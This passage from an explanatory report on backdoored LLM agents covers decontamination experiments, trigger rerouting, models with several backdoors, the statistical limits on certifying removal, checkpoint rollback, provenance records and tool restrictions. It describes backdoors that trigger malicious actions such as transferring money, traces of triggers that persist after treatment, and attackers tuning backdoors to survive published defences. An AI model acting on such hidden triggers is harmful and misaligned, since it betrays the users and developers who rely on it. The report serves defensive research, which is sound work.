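In the last step, the researchers removed B by training the model on examples that contained B's trigger and ended in good behaviour. In one version of these examples, the model did the user's task. In the other, it announced the trigger, declined the malicious action and then did the task. Afterwards, A's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and in 14 of 18 with the second. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so it isn't clear that the first version is better.

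The last step was less effective than these counts suggest, because a disproportionate share of the runs came from cases in which A hadn't persisted after B was installed. Still, Huang and colleagues report that the step erased nearly all the backdoors that had survived until then. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, by about 4 percentage points with the first version.

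### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The experiments show that a model can keep recognising a trigger after it stops taking the malicious action. After the version of training that kept the announcement, the model still announced B's trigger every time but no longer carried out B's action. It was trained to do this, so the result shows only that the announcement and the action can be separated. The rerouted cases are more informative, because nobody had trained the model to keep announcing A's trigger.

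The researchers also examined one model with J-lens, a tool that estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to produce. Before decontamination, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers. Afterward, words from a normal answer dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten strongest candidates.

It is hard to know how much these traces matter. Trigger-related words were also prominent when the untreated model read an input without the trigger, so they don't show that the model recognised the trigger in a particular input. But a model that still recognises a trigger might need little further training to act on it again. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, the backdoor returned when later training removed the pirate style. Huang and colleagues' experiments ended with the removal of B, so they don't show whether later updates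 could bring A back.

### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case the developer removes some. Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model and then installed B. Installing B erased 28 of 78 backdoors (36%), compared with 56% of those planted alone. Most of the additional backdoors that were not erased were rerouted or partly survived. Training B away then left the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

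Another experiment tested the case where a developer had learned one of the original triggers. Training that backdoor away also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. It removed all 18 of the others in models with three backdoors, and 30 of 36 in models with four.

The result depended on which trigger the developer knew. Removing the backdoor triggered by network addresses helped least, and in one case a backdoor that transferred money still worked every time. A developer who finds a real backdoor therefore has good reason to remove it, but can't assume afterwards that the model contains no others.

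### How far the result goes

Huang and colleagues used only one model and one benchmark, and none of their backdoors was built to persist. None of the three studies of decontamination tried it on P-Trojan, PersistBD or VPI. P-Trojan and PersistBD would be a much harder test, because their designers tried to make ordinary training reinforce the backdoor. The examples that remove B look much like ordinary training data with an unfamiliar trigger added, so they might reinforce such a backdoor too.

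The attacker's and the defender's backdoors were also similar, since both taught the model to announce a trigger, perform an unrelated task and return to its original task. Iwahana and colleagues found that decontamination needs the two backdoors to have the same purpose. Huang and colleagues' success with backdoors that trigger different actions may depend on this shared routine. A real attacker would have good reason to avoid the routine, because the announcement would reveal the backdoor. A VPI attack that slants an answer doesn't use it either.

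Whether a backdoor survived also depended on the recordings used to plant it. The researchers replanted five backdoors that had survived B's installation, this time using recordings from a different teacher model. All five started at 100% with either set of recordings, but installing B erased four of the replanted ones.

In Li and colleagues' tests, a defence aimed at one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked on attacks made in another. Decontamination takes few enough resources to be worth trying on a suspect model, but the evidence for it comes from backdoors that were fairly easy to remove.

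### Why nobody can certify removal

Suppose a developer knows one trigger, treats the model, and then sees no malicious actions in 100 triggered tests. If the true ASR is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

An ASR of 3% would still produce about 30 malicious actions if the agent met the trigger 1,000 times. If no attack succeeds in $n$ tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the ASR is roughly $3/n$, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. The 17 tasks in the BEEAR experiment leave an ASR of up to 16% plausible.

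More tests can lower this limit as far as the developer can afford, but only for that trigger and for tasks like the ones in the test. The goal of removal is much broader. In Zeng and colleagues' notation, the treated model $F$ should satisfy

$$F(x) = F(\text{insert}(x, t))$$

for every request and every way of inserting the trigger $t$. With an unknown $t$, the developer can't test even one case. After decontamination, for example, it can confirm that B has gone, but B was never the threat.

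If a method removed 95% of the backdoors in an experiment, a developer can't assume it has a 95% chance of working on its own model. That estimate would be reasonable if the model's backdoor were a random draw from the same collection, but an attacker can run the published method first and release a backdoor that survives it.

When the trigger is known, the developer should compare whole responses with and without it, because counting only the original target behaviour would miss trigger shifting and rerouting. The developer also has to test the version it will release and repeat the tests after later updates, since some backdoors have come back during training. These tests can't show that the model has no backdoor, so the developer should report which triggers it tested, on which tasks, and what limits the results put on the ASR.

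### Going back to a trusted checkpoint

A developer can discard the suspect weights instead of trying to remove the backdoor from them. If it saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) before training on the poisoned data, it can return to that checkpoint and repeat the later training without that data. This discards any backdoor learned after the checkpoint, whatever its trigger.

The main drawback of returning to a checkpoint from before the poisoning is the lost training. Cursor's coding agent can go through an update cycle in about five hours, so a developer on that schedule who discovered month-old poisoning might have to discard over 140 cycles, including any safety fixes among them. Storing checkpoints is a smaller problem, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

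The developer also needs to know when the poison entered. Reverting to a checkpoint saved after that point keeps the backdoor, and retraining on the same data plants it again. Reverting doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the base model, because every checkpoint the developer owns then descends from it. The developer then has to switch to a different base model, which may be less capable and must still come from a supplier the developer trusts. An agent's saved memory and files need separate cleaning.

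### Tracing data and weights

Records of origin (provenance) can help a developer decide how far back to go. A useful record for data lists the supplier of each example and when the developer collected it. A useful record for weights lists the parent model and the data used in each round of training. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the developer can use these records to find every model trained on its examples.

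The record has to cover more than the immediate source of the data. In the environment poisoning experiments, a developer's own teacher agent produced the poisoned recordings, so a label naming only the teacher would be accurate but would make the data look safe. If the record also listed the web pages and tools the teacher had used, a developer who later found a malicious page could remove every recording that included it.

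Provenance records don't show whether a model has a backdoor. A signature on a weights file, like one on a memory entry, identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the contents are safe. A malicious supplier can also lie about its data. Keeping good records takes work, and a strict policy would exclude much of the anonymous web text and many of the free models that make development cheap. Even under such a policy, as few as 250 documents from an accepted source could be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

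### Limiting the agent's tools

Limits on tools take a different approach and leave the backdoor in place. The software around the agent checks each action, so a model that responds to a trigger may still be unable to do harm. The expected number of harmful actions is roughly

$$N \times \text{ASR} \times (1 - b),$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks in which the trigger appears and $b$ is the share of malicious actions that the software blocks. If the trigger appears in ten tasks, the ASR is 100% and the software blocks 90% of malicious actions, one gets through. The developer doesn't have to know the trigger to set such limits.

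Obvious rules could restrict most of the actions in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The software could require confirmation before a payment to a new recipient or a password change, allow email only to approved addresses, and keep the agent out of folders that hold credentials. These rules have to be in ordinary software or account permissions, because a written instruction to the agent would work only if the backdoored model obeyed it.

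Every rule also blocks or delays some legitimate work. An agent that can't email strangers can't answer new customers, and people who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. An attacker can choose a target behaviour that the rules still allow. Tool limits don't prevent slanted answers, and they do little to stop an agent from always choosing the same legitimate translation service.

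Huang and colleagues suggest that future work test CaMeL, a system-level defence, alongside decontamination. CaMeL was designed to stop prompt injection. One model plans the agent's actions from the user's request, and a separate model without tools reads outside text. In principle, this should also help against a backdoor whose trigger is in a web page or tool output, because the planning model never sees the trigger. It would help less if the trigger were in the user's request, since a backdoored planner could write the malicious action into the plan. CaMeL's rules on where data may go might still stop that action, but they would then also stop some tasks that need the same flow of data.
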